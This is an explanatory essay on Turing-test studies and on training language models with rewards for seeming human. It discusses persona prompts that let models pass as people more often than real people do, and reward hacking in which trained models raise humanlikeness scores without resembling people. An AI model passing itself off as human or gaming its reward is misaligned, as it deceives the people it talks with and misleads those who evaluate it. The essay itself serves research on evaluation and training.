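# What training for judged humanlikeness rewards: human behaviour or stereotypes of it

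## How humanlikeness is judged and how a judgement becomes a reward

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner, the witness, and decides whether that partner is a person or a machine. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. It most directly measures something narrower, judged humanlikeness, which is how often or how confidently a judge takes a witness for a human. A language model or a statistical classifier can also act as the judge, and developers can then train another model to score higher.

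A model can score higher than an exact imitation of people would, so that score does not measure resemblance to people. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) asked judges to choose which of two witnesses was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. If it had conversed exactly as the human witnesses did, judges would have picked it half the time, so a machine that reliably does better must differ from the people it beats. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's "internal model" of humanlikeness, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. Real people may fit that internal model less well than a machine does.

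### The test formats

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and then says whether it is a human or a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran such a test with 500 people and a five-minute limit on each conversation. Judges called real people human 67% of the time, GPT-4 54%, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 50%. They called ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, human 22% of the time, which shows that they were not guessing at random.

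Jones and Bergen treat 50%, the rate expected by chance in this format, as the pass mark. But a machine's rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for people in the same experiment, because a judge who calls every witness human gives every machine a score of 100% without distinguishing machines from people. Here the 13-point gap between people and GPT-4 was statistically significant, so judges as a group responded somewhat differently to the two, even though they were at chance on GPT-4 alone.

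When AI systems were poor, a fluent partner was obviously a person. As judges come to expect more of machines, they mistake more real people for machines, which helps explain why real people scored only 67%. This undermines the strict rule that *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017) proposed for the two-party format, under which a machine passes only if no judge identifies it as a machine. Walsh allowed that fooling 90% of judges might be enough, but the people in the 2024 experiment would have failed by that standard too.

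In the three-party format, which most scholars regard as Turing's original, the judge talks to a person and a machine side by side and must pick one as the human, so no judge can call everyone human. The machine's win rate and the judge's accuracy therefore add up to 100%, and a win rate of 50% means the judge cannot tell the two apart. A win rate far from 50% in either direction means the judge can. If it is far above 50%, judges are picking up a real difference but mistaking the machine for the human. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the human 73% of the time.

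Jones and Bergen argue against concluding that such a model has failed at imitation. People differ too, and if two real people competed as witnesses, one might win more often because of personality or manner of expression. This is a fair point. A high win rate shows that the model differs from typical human witnesses in some way that judges favour, but it doesn't show that no person talks like that.

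Results near chance also need care, because small experiments easily produce them. In a Finnish test from September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*, judges gave 17 correct and 16 incorrect final verdicts in 36 games, with 3 undecided. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to expose the machine. They did not obviously do so, but judges with a true accuracy of 60% could easily have produced the same tally.

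In other formats, the judge cannot ask questions. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave new judges 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party test, half with human witnesses and half with machines. This is called a displaced Turing test when the new judges are people, and a reverse or inverted Turing test when the judge is a machine. Because the transcripts are evenly split, random guessing would give 50% accuracy in both.

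The 109 students who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, which is near chance, but they were not guessing. They recognised ELIZA as a machine in 85% of cases and the best GPT-4 witness in only 22%. Accuracy for each witness is more informative than the average, which can be near chance even when accuracy is well above chance for some witnesses and well below it for others. GPT-4 as a judge was right 36.4% of the time, well below chance, which again suggests that the judgements reflected a real difference between humans and machines but interpreted it the wrong way round.

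The name "reverse Turing test" has had several uses. Walsh applies it both to a person pretending to be a computer and to the CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to check that a visitor is human. Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test as a thought experiment in 1996. To pass, the machine judge had to succeed and fail where human judges do. The broad sense, any test with a machine as the judge, is the useful one for training purposes. Some reverse tests also have the judge compare a human with a machine, as in the three-party Turing test. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) presents 557 pairs of transcripts, each with one human and one machine witness, and a judge that cannot tell them apart scores 50%.

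### From a verdict to a training signal

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens before it. It writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and then adjust it with further training.

A prompt is the text a model responds to, and a persona prompt tells the model what character to present. The persona prompt behind the 73% result described a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. A prompt affects the model only while it is present, but training can make a character permanent because it changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities.

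*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the original training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions with good answers. The model learns to imitate these examples token by token.

A reward model is a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number, the reward, for any piece of text. It learns from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked a favourite. The usual recipe, after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

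σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and σ turns their difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%, the same as GPT-4.5's win rate over real people. A reward model that fitted those judgements would have to score GPT-4.5's conversations, on average, about a point above the humans'.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answers many prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the marked pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the favoured answer relative to the rejected one.

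Both RLHF and DPO need a limit on how far training changes the model, because a model trained only to raise a score can end up writing nonsense. In RLHF, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model they started with. A heavier penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. DPO has a setting with the same effect.

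Judges can be asked which answer is better, as in ordinary preference training, or which they think a human wrote. The training procedure is the same either way, but asking the second question trains the model for judged humanlikeness. Several groups have now built rewards of this kind.

The most direct conversion is that of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, who train a model to stand in for particular users of chat services and forums. A judge model sees a user's history and two replies, one by the real user and one by the model in training. It rates them from 1 (the real reply is surely the human one) to 7 (the model's reply is). The reward is

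(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

where s is the rating. A rating of 4, a dead heat, earns 0.5. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues put in the cap because a reply that looks much more human than a real human's is a likely sign of reward hacking, that is, of raising the score without achieving what the score stands for. They had seen this happen in preliminary runs. The cap removes the incentive to win by a wide margin, though a narrow win over the real person still earns more than a tie.

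In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) gave GPT-5 pairs of Turing test transcripts and asked it which witness was human and why. They condensed the resulting 2,735 reasons into 32 traits and later kept 16. A language model rates a conversation on each trait, and the conversation's score is a weighted sum of these ratings. The largest positive weights went to brief, casual replies and to small typos with uneven punctuation. They then had various models produce seven conversations for each of 1,800 invented characters and paired those whose scores differed clearly. They used the resulting 7,175 pairs for training with DPO.

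The traits in that design came from a judge's reasons, but Hasan and colleagues fitted the weights to which witness was actually human, not to anyone's verdict. A reward of this sort is therefore partly based on real behaviour, though less than it seems, because both conversations in every training pair came from machines. The pairs contain no example of what a person would have written.

At the other extreme, the judge gives only a verdict. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a language model classified a sentence as written by a person or a machine, and its answer was the reward. The reward kept rising while the trained model's output grew strange, and the developers concluded that they needed to train their own judge.

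### Judged humanlikeness, actual human-likeness and preference

Actual humanlikeness is how closely the distribution of a model's behaviour matches that of a stated human population. It can differ from judged humanlikeness, and both can differ from preference. In an invented example, someone posts on a neighbourhood forum that they have spilled red wine on a carpet. One possible reply is a numbered list of six steps with a warning about bleach. Another is "omg nooo i did this at xmas lol, salt n pray". A third is "Cold water and keep blotting, worked for us."

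Readers who want a clean carpet may well prefer the list. A judge looking for AI may pick the slangy reply as the human one. But if most of the neighbours write short, plain replies, a model that matched them would mostly produce the third, along with some slang, since a few neighbours write that way. A model that always wrote in slang would not match the neighbours, even though any one of its replies could have come from one of them. The population also has to be stated, because a model that matches the neighbours may be a poor match for first-year students.

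There is already some evidence that the two kinds of humanlikeness differ in practice. Hager and colleagues reused transcripts from the three-party experiment of 2026, in which judges had found the human in 68.53% of games against models without a persona prompt but only 39.85% against models with one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that works from statistical patterns in the wording, did about equally well on both. So the persona changed human judges' verdicts without removing the statistical traces of a machine. This result shows that there is a difference but reveals little about what it is. GPTZero was right only 59.02% of the time on ELIZA, which any reader can spot, so it seems to recognise the wording of modern language models in particular.

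In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers rewarded a model according to another model's judgement of its replies. Training raised the reward but lowered the probability that the model gave to what people had actually said in the same conversations. That probability fell further when the model wrote out its reasoning before replying.

### Three claims

These results raise the suspicion that training for judged humanlikeness teaches a model a stereotype of people. This suspicion depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

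One claim is that judges use a simplified picture of people. Judges rely on cues, which are features such as a typo or a short message. A stereotype here is a belief that exaggerates the traits that distinguish people from what the judge expects of AI. Researchers can test the claim by comparing how much judges rely on each cue with how well it separates people from machines. If the two match for most cues, the claim is wrong.

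To test the further claim that optimisation pushes a model toward that picture, one can compare the same model before and after training and check whether the cues that judges credit have become more frequent. They might not, because the penalty could keep the model where it was, or because the model could learn to satisfy quirks of one particular judge that match nobody's idea of a person, as may have happened in *Echo-N1*. If the claim is right, the model will probably learn a performed persona, a consistent character that it presents because the character scores well, perhaps with memories of a life it has not had.

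The last claim is that the result departs measurably from how people behave. The clearest sign would be overshoot, where the model shows a supposedly human trait more often or more strongly than people do. Only a comparison with a stated human population can settle this. The answer is not obvious in advance, because training toward an exaggerated picture of people could still make the model more like them. An assistant that never makes typos before this training is already unlike people, and could get closer to them for quite a while before it makes more typos than they do.

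## Tests in which people picked the model over the real person

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate over real people came from very short conversations. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a paid research platform. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as a human witness. The judge sent the first message to both witnesses and, after five minutes at most, gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a reason. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages, each limited to 300 characters, so a typical judge saw about four short replies from each witness.

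### The effect of the persona prompt

GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each took part both with and without a persona. Even without a persona, the models were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. They were also given recent news and facts that the participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added the young, introverted character and the slang. GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA served as weaker comparisons. The table shows how often judges picked each AI witness over the person.

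| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half of its games in both groups. Llama did so only on Prolific and nearly tied among the undergraduates, for an overall win rate of 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. The same model played under both prompts, so its gain of 37 points must come almost entirely from the added instructions. Jones and Bergen did not test the slang, the shyness and the youth separately, so nobody knows which of them raised the win rate.

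The researchers chose this persona and these models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The main experiment used new games, so the choice did not inflate the win rates, but they compare a machine selected for seeming human with people who were not selected that way. If judges were perfectly consistent, a person who seemed more human than 73% of other people would also win 73% of the time, and about one person in four would do at least that well. Real judges are inconsistent, which pulls every witness's win rate towards 50%, so fewer than one person in four would win that often.

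The human witnesses also had the same goal as the machine, to convince the judge, but no coaching on what character to present. Jones and Bergen remark that people might have equalled the model if they too had role-played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If people coached this way won as often as GPT-4.5 did, its advantage would come from the character, and the judges would be rewarding one type of person over people in general.

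The persona's benefit does not seem to come from the character being younger than the real witnesses, because it helped GPT-4.5 at least as much when they were about the same age. It added 42 points to the model's win rate among the undergraduates, who were 21 on average, and 33 points among the Prolific participants, who were 39 on average. GPT-4.5 did better on Prolific, but so did every other AI witness, including ELIZA, which suggests that the undergraduates were better judges.

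Jones and Bergen tested whether more time would help judges in a replication with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, all of which lasted the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. It won 59% of its 150 games, which is only marginally above chance, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 67%. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% could be due to the extra time or the change of model. Llama is a fairer comparison because it played in both versions. Its win rate on Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, a difference small enough to be chance. Longer conversations may reduce the persona's advantage, but 15 minutes was not enough for judges to identify the person reliably.

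### What judges asked and what they went by

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but only 12% of the games in the five-minute experiment included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human.

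Judges were most often correct when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because their training data contain many of them. They also caution that the strange messages may not have caused the better verdicts, since more skilful judges may have been more likely to send them.

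Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many had only a gut feeling. The reasons that most often accompanied correct verdicts were how a witness handled questions and whether the witness lacked some piece of knowledge.

Judges who chose a witness because it had made an error or didn't know something were right more often than most. In those games, the witness they chose tended to be the person. This is hard to square with an explanation Bergen gives in UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models succeeded because they made mistakes as a human would. Spelling mistakes may be different, since Jones and Bergen count typos under linguistic style.

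### The judge's internal model

Jones and Bergen argue that verdicts depend on the judge's internal model. If so, a machine can beat a real person by not behaving as the judge expects AI to behave, even if it is not especially like people.

ELIZA's wins are the best evidence that this happens. ELIZA follows simple rules and often responds oddly, and some judges picked it as the human because it was unpleasant to talk to. One called the witness sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges expected an AI to be a polite, helpful assistant, and ELIZA wasn't. GPT-4o without a persona was far more fluent but won no more often. Some of ELIZA's 23% win rate probably reflects inattention, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge, but inattention doesn't explain the reasons these judges gave.

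The explanation is plausible, but after the fact one can say of any winner that it fitted the judge's idea of a person. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure what judges expect before the game and then predict the verdicts from those expectations. Jones and Bergen do infer that the results should change as people's expectations change, which later experiments could check. If enough bots write in lower-case slang, judges will start to associate it with bots, and the persona that won these games should start to lose.

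### Whether tricks alone can win

The models may have won partly through superficial tricks, such as using vocabulary that judges do not associate with AI. Jones and Bergen grant that the judges' reasons partly support this, since they emphasise linguistic style. However, they argue that a model can fail for superficial reasons but "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone", because each verdict in a three-party test compares it with a real person. To pass, it must seem more human than half of the people it meets.

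This doesn't follow from the format. Suppose both witnesses make competent small talk, which a person and a modern model can easily do for four replies. The judge then has little to go on except manner, and a judge who associates slang with people will pick the witness who uses more of it. Direct comparison can even give a superficial cue more influence, because nothing the two witnesses have in common helps the judge tell them apart.

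The win rates support a weaker version of the argument. ELIZA, which had an unusual manner but little competence, won 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 without a persona had competence but not the manner, and won 36%. With the persona it had both, and won 73%. So a trick without competence loses to real people, as Jones and Bergen say. But competence alone also loses, and GPT-4.5 won most of the time only with the persona. "Trick" may be too dismissive a word for what the persona added, since a consistent character can affect what a witness talks about as well as how it writes.

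More direct evidence comes from *Cultural Competence in Context*, the Finnish test in which judges identified the human at about chance. Each judge put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2. After every pair of answers, the judge picked the human and gave a reason, which produced 178 verdicts across the 36 games. In 23 of these, the judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human. The cue seems sensible, since spoken and formal Finnish differ considerably. Yet only 2 of the 23 verdicts were correct, while 15 were wrong and the judges were too unsure of the other 6 to count them either way. In most of these rounds, then, the model beat a real person on a superficial cue in a direct comparison, which should not happen if the argument about tricks is right.

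One judge mistook the model for the human because its answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form. The judge had asked what advice the two witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. The model said to worry less about what others think and to do the things you like even if they are a bit embarrassing. The human said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18.

### Which questions misled the Finnish judges

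The Finnish researchers sorted all 178 verdicts by the kind of evidence the judge relied on, and scored each strategy with

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

A score of 1 means every verdict was right, and 0 is the score expected from guessing. Judges who relied on language, including grammar, typos and colloquialisms, scored −0.35 over 58 verdicts. Those who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and routines, scored 0.14 over 73 verdicts. Those who relied on their knowledge of language models' abilities and limits scored 0.29 over 24 verdicts, though this last result narrowly missed statistical significance. Relying on evidence of physical surroundings or on consistency with earlier answers made no clear difference.

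Overall accuracy was at chance, but some strategies helped judges and one, which half of them started with, made them less accurate. Confidence was not a reliable guide either, since judges who had looked for a personal self at least once were less sure of their final verdicts than those who had not. The scores for each strategy are approximate because the two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts. The count for colloquial Finnish is more reliable because it includes only cases in which the judge explicitly named the cue.

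The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to write a suitable persona prompt. Bergen had said that the models in his own study could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 worked it out well enough that judges identified the human only at chance level. The software also helped by giving it the length of the human's answer and an instruction to write about the same amount, which removed a cue that judges might otherwise have used.

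The prompt the model produced describes a character meant to seem human, a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes in incomplete sentences, forgets details, hesitates and is sometimes evasive or sarcastic. The character avoids lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly validation and understanding things too quickly. Much of this describes a person as the opposite of a chatbot. The character is young and informal, like the English-language persona, although nobody had told the model to make the character young.

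It is less clear whether the model wrote more colloquially than Finns usually do in a chat. The 23 verdicts come only from rounds in which the judge noticed colloquial language and thought it important. The human witnesses may also have written more formally than usual because they were taking part in a university study. Settling this would require counting colloquial forms in all the answers and in ordinary Finnish chats.

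### Judges who could only read

In the largest study of this kind, machines had a much narrower advantage, and only in particular cases. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were writing image captions, giving a word in response to another word, and holding a conversation. The other three were naming an image's dominant colour, naming three objects in it, and looking at it while a device recorded eye movements, which the AI systems had to predict. In each test, a judge saw one response and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The percentages below are averages over all the AI systems in each task.

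| Task | People's responses called human | AI responses called human |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 54% |
| Word associations | 58% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% |
| Dominant colour | 55% | 39% |
| Objects in an image | 53% | 37% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% |

People did better than the machines in every task, so these judges did not generally find the machines more human. The result that seems closest to GPT-4.5's is in the manuscript version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, which breaks down the judgments by who was talking. Judges called conversations between two people human 64% of the time, and those between two AIs 57% of the time. When both sides were Blenderbot, a Meta chatbot that predates ChatGPT, judges called the conversation human 67% of the time.

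Blenderbot's three-point lead over people is weak evidence, because it was the best of several systems, and the best of several will often come out a little ahead by luck. Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга* ("Humanity Failed the Turing Test"), a news report on the published study, notes that even the seven-point gap between 64% and 57% was not statistically significant. Blenderbot's lead also disappeared when it talked to a person. Judges then called it human only 49% of the time, perhaps because they could compare it with the person in the same conversation.

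These three figures are also old. They all appear in an earlier version of the manuscript by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), which had 82 conversations rather than the later version's 510, so they probably describe the older chatbots.

A more recent model did better. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o perform all six tasks without training it for any of them, and summarised how well judges could detect it as

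D = ½ × [P(judged human | human) + P(judged AI | AI)].

A value of 0.5 means that judges called people and the machine human equally often. When the value, D, is below 0.5, they called the machine human more often, by 1 − 2D. GPT-4o's values ranged from 0.56 for eye movements to 0.44 for naming objects, so judges called its lists of objects human about 12 percentage points more often than people's lists. Slang and shyness cannot explain this, because the answers were only three words long. The result suggests that machines can sometimes seem more human than people without playing a character, although Zhang and colleagues describe all six values only as close to 0.5.

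### What simple classifiers could see

For each task, Zhang and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a simple program that learns to separate two groups of examples. It correctly classified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. It was also clearly better than people on word associations, objects and eye movements, and worse only on colours. In conversation, it did better overall even though it was given only one sentence at a time and the human judges could read everything.

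The classifiers show that the responses contained evidence of their origin that people did not use. Blenderbot was the hardest system for people to detect in conversation and the easiest for the classifier. Its individual sentences evidently differed from those of people, but in ways that did not make it seem less human to a reader. A system can therefore seem very human to people while resembling them poorly. Zhang and colleagues compared properties such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of parts of speech, and found none that reliably separated people from machines across the tasks, so the classifiers must have relied on subtler combinations.

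The comparison with human judges is not quite fair, because the classifiers had trained on many labelled examples and the people had seen none. When the researchers cut the classifiers' training to match the few examples that people could practise on with feedback, people did better than the classifiers on captions and about as well on conversation. The classifiers kept their lead on word associations, objects and eye movements. The classifiers also did less well on AI systems missing from their training, and slightly worse than people in conversation, so part of their advantage came from familiarity with particular systems.

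People given feedback on practice trials showed no statistically significant improvement at the same skill. A group of 33 AI experts was better than other judges at recognising machine responses to the language tasks, but no better at recognising human ones. Knowing more about AI seems to give judges a more accurate idea of how machines respond, but not of how people do.

### Live questioning without a good persona

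Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which each judge put their own questions to a person and GPT-3.5 through a mobile app. Every judge correctly identified the person. Antipov reports that there were only ten conversations, so the result is weak evidence against Jones and Bergen. Judges who are right 75% of the time would get all ten right about one time in eighteen.

GPT-3.5 also sometimes revealed that it was an AI when refusing a question, and its timing and message lengths differed from those of someone typing on a phone. It had a randomly generated personal profile but struggled to talk convincingly about values and emotions, so personal details alone do not make an effective persona. In a follow-up with 28 judges and 188 trials, the researchers used Llama 3 70B with its safeguards disabled. The judges no longer identified the model every time, though they improved as the conversations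 grew longer. Because the follow-up changed both the model and the safeguards, it does not establish how much of the judges' original success was due to the refusals.

### Little at stake, and no shared history

No one in the American or Finnish experiments earned anything extra for a correct verdict. The undergraduates received course credit, the Prolific participants were paid for taking part, and the Finns got a chance to win a gift card. Judges with more to gain might have thought harder and relied less on a typo or a turn of phrase. Jones and Bergen say future tests should vary incentives, practice and feedback, among other things.

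The lack of incentives matters just as much for the human witnesses. Someone waiting for a study to end may give flat, minimal answers, and a model that always makes an effort could then win by being more engaged. This could explain the 73% instead of, or as well as, the model matching a stereotype of humans. Paying human witnesses whenever the judge picks them would help to separate the two explanations. If the model's lead then disappeared, lack of effort would be the likelier cause.

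The judges and witnesses were also strangers, or at most students at the same university. The undergraduates could ask about campus lunch spots and current slang, and they were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, but most still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over a fellow student. No judge in these tests was looking for someone they already knew. A friend could compare the replies with that person's habits instead of relying on a general idea of how people write.

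## Which cues people take as signs of a human

Judges who don't know a witness have to rely on cues, and they may misjudge how useful a cue is. A cue's value is how well it separates people from machines in the texts at hand, and its weight is how much it sways the verdict. The reasons judges gave in the three-party tests cannot establish either, because people often misreport what swayed them and because a cue's value depends on all the texts, including those in which nobody noticed it. To measure value and weight, researchers have to measure the cue in every text and compare it with both who wrote the text and what judges decided.

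### What the text reveals and what judges use

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, did this with 3,824 human judges. They used eight short scenes from the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which a character lies, is ironic or misunderstands something, and the reader has to explain what is going on in the character's mind. People and GPT-4 wrote answers. The researchers kept only answers that earned full marks, so that mistakes about the story would not reveal which answer was the machine's, and paired each machine answer with a person's answer to the same question. This produced 119 pairs, and they made another 120 with GPT-5 and a new group of people. They did not tell the models to imitate people.

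Each judge read one scene and one pair of answers. Half of the judges had to pick the AI's answer, and the other half had to pick the human's. All the judges then explained their choice.

The researchers measured twelve features of every answer, including length, typos, punctuation, needless repetition and conversational tone. They had drawn up the list from the explanations that judges gave. A statistical model then learned to tell from these features which answer was the human's:

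P(human answer came first) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂)

Here xᵢ is the difference between the first and second answers on feature i, wᵢ is the weight the model learns for that feature, and σ again turns a number into a probability. Zhao and colleagues call this the encoding model, because it shows how much information the text contains about its source. It was 98.3% accurate for the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% accurate for the GPT-5 pairs.

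A similar model, the readout model, predicts which answer the judges chose, so its weights show which features influenced them. The researchers compare the two models' weights using the cosine of the angle between them, which they call alignment. Alignment is 1 if judges weight every feature in proportion to its value as a cue, about 0 if the two sets of weights are unrelated, and −1 if the proportions match but judges read every feature backwards.

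They measured the judges' success as sensitivity,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is how often judges picked the first answer when it was the right one, F is how often they picked it when it was the wrong one, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0, and a negative value means that judges were systematically wrong. With only a few judges per pair and a correction for small numbers, a perfect record works out at about 2.6.

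| Judges and machine | d′, finding the AI | d′, finding the human | Alignment, finding the AI | Alignment, finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 | 0.57 | −0.76 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Judges used the evidence fairly well when telling GPT-4 from people. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. Length was the most informative feature, and judges relied on it heavily, correctly taking longer answers as a sign of GPT-4. Nothing in this comparison suggests that they had a badly distorted picture of people.

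GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, but could now be told apart by their denser punctuation and, still, by their lack of typos. Judges made little use of either cue and kept treating the longer answer as the machine's. Between the two generations, the encoding model's accuracy fell by only about six percentage points, but judges' sensitivity fell by nearly half when they looked for the AI and by three quarters when they looked for the human. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges were applying rules of thumb learned from earlier models. In support of this, judges who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answer, ignored length and gave weight to punctuation and typos.

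But frequent users had no such advantage when they had to find the human. In a forced choice between two answers, "Which is the AI?" and "Which is the human?" are logically the same question, but people did much better at the first. AI expertise had also helped judges recognise machines but not people. Asking judges which text is human may therefore give developers noisier and less accurate verdicts than asking which is the AI, even for the same texts.

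### GPT-4 and GPT-5 as judges

GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer both when it had to find the AI and when it had to find the human. The AI's answer was usually longer, so GPT-4 was usually right in the first task and wrong in the second. It also favoured whichever answer came first. Its preference for longer text seems not to have depended on the question, so a reward based on such a judge would mostly reward length.

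GPT-5, by contrast, associated typos with people, and dense punctuation and repetition with machines. It did so in both tasks, and weighted each cue nearly in proportion to how well it distinguished the two. So a model can judge the same texts far better than people can, even when an earlier run of that model wrote some of them.

The researchers also compared the judges' explanations with the features that had influenced their choices, which they call meta-readout. They used GPT-4o to code the explanations, and two researchers checked its work on 379 of them. People who had judged GPT-4's answers described their own reasoning moderately well. The alignment between their stated and actual weights was 0.64 when they were finding the AI and 0.62 when they were finding the human. When GPT-5 was the judge, alignment was only 0.30 in both tasks. Its explanations included many of the features that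 had influenced its choices but often got their direction wrong. For example, they listed an analytical tone and more detail as signs of AI, although both had made GPT-5 more likely to judge an answer as human.

This matters for designs such as *HAL*, which took its list of human traits from the reasons GPT-5 gave. Such a list may name sensible features but be unreliable about whether each one suggests a human or a machine, so it helped that *HAL* fitted its weights to whether the source was actually human.

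### Choosing profiles to suit the judges

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) worked out which cues people rely on, then used those cues to choose machine-written texts that people would find more human than human-written ones. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in 2023.

The researchers collected short self-descriptions from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write more. In three main experiments, 4,000 people rated a mixture of real and generated descriptions and identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time. A bonus for accuracy did not improve results for dating profiles, and immediate feedback did not improve them for freelancers' profiles. So a lack of effort does not explain the poor results, at least for judges who only read.

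Judges agreed with each other slightly more than chance, so they must have shared some habits. To find these, Jakesch and colleagues fitted one regression to the judges' verdicts and another to the true source, using the same 15 features in both. Only three features were linked to the same source in both regressions. Judges took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI and conversational words as a sign of a human, and each was in fact more common in text from the source they linked it to.

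Judges misinterpreted four features. They took grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, but all three were more common in the human profiles. They took contractions as a sign of a human, but the machines used more of them. Most of the remaining features affected verdicts but were not reliably related to whether a human or a machine wrote the profile. The clearest examples were words about family and first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my", which made a profile seem human although machines used them just as much.

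The profiles gave judges some evidence of who had written them, but not much, since these models had learned to write from real profiles. The researchers asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles that were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who had written them. A rule that called a profile AI if at least one in three readers had marked it was right 58.8% of the time. The judges who were asked directly who had written the profiles were right 51.7% of the time, apparently because their misleading cues cancelled out their useful ones.

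In the final three experiments, the researchers generated many new profiles, used statistical models to predict which ones judges would find human, and kept the top fifth. New judges then rated a sample of 100 of these for each website, along with ordinary machine profiles and real people's profiles. They called the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary machine profiles and 51.7% for real people's. The rate for selected profiles was 71% on the freelancing site.

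These predictions matched individual verdicts only about 58% of the time. Choosing the highest scorers still gave the machine a 14-point lead over real people, because this selection adds up many weak preferences. Training a model to raise such a score applies the same selection more strongly.

One of the selected profiles for the freelancing site describes an invented mother of three and grandmother of two in Iowa, who loves telling stories and admits that she is a master of nothing. It says very little about her work. A real freelancer's profile in the same data lists 19 years in journalism and the kinds of executives they have interviewed. One example proves little, but a score based on family words and the first person would probably be higher for the grandmother's profile.

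People do mention their families, and the judges' only mistake was to assume that a machine would not. A judge can therefore have an accurate idea of people and still reward the wrong thing, since a machine that mentions family in every profile would gain each time. The experiments do not establish how often the selected profiles mentioned family compared with real ones.

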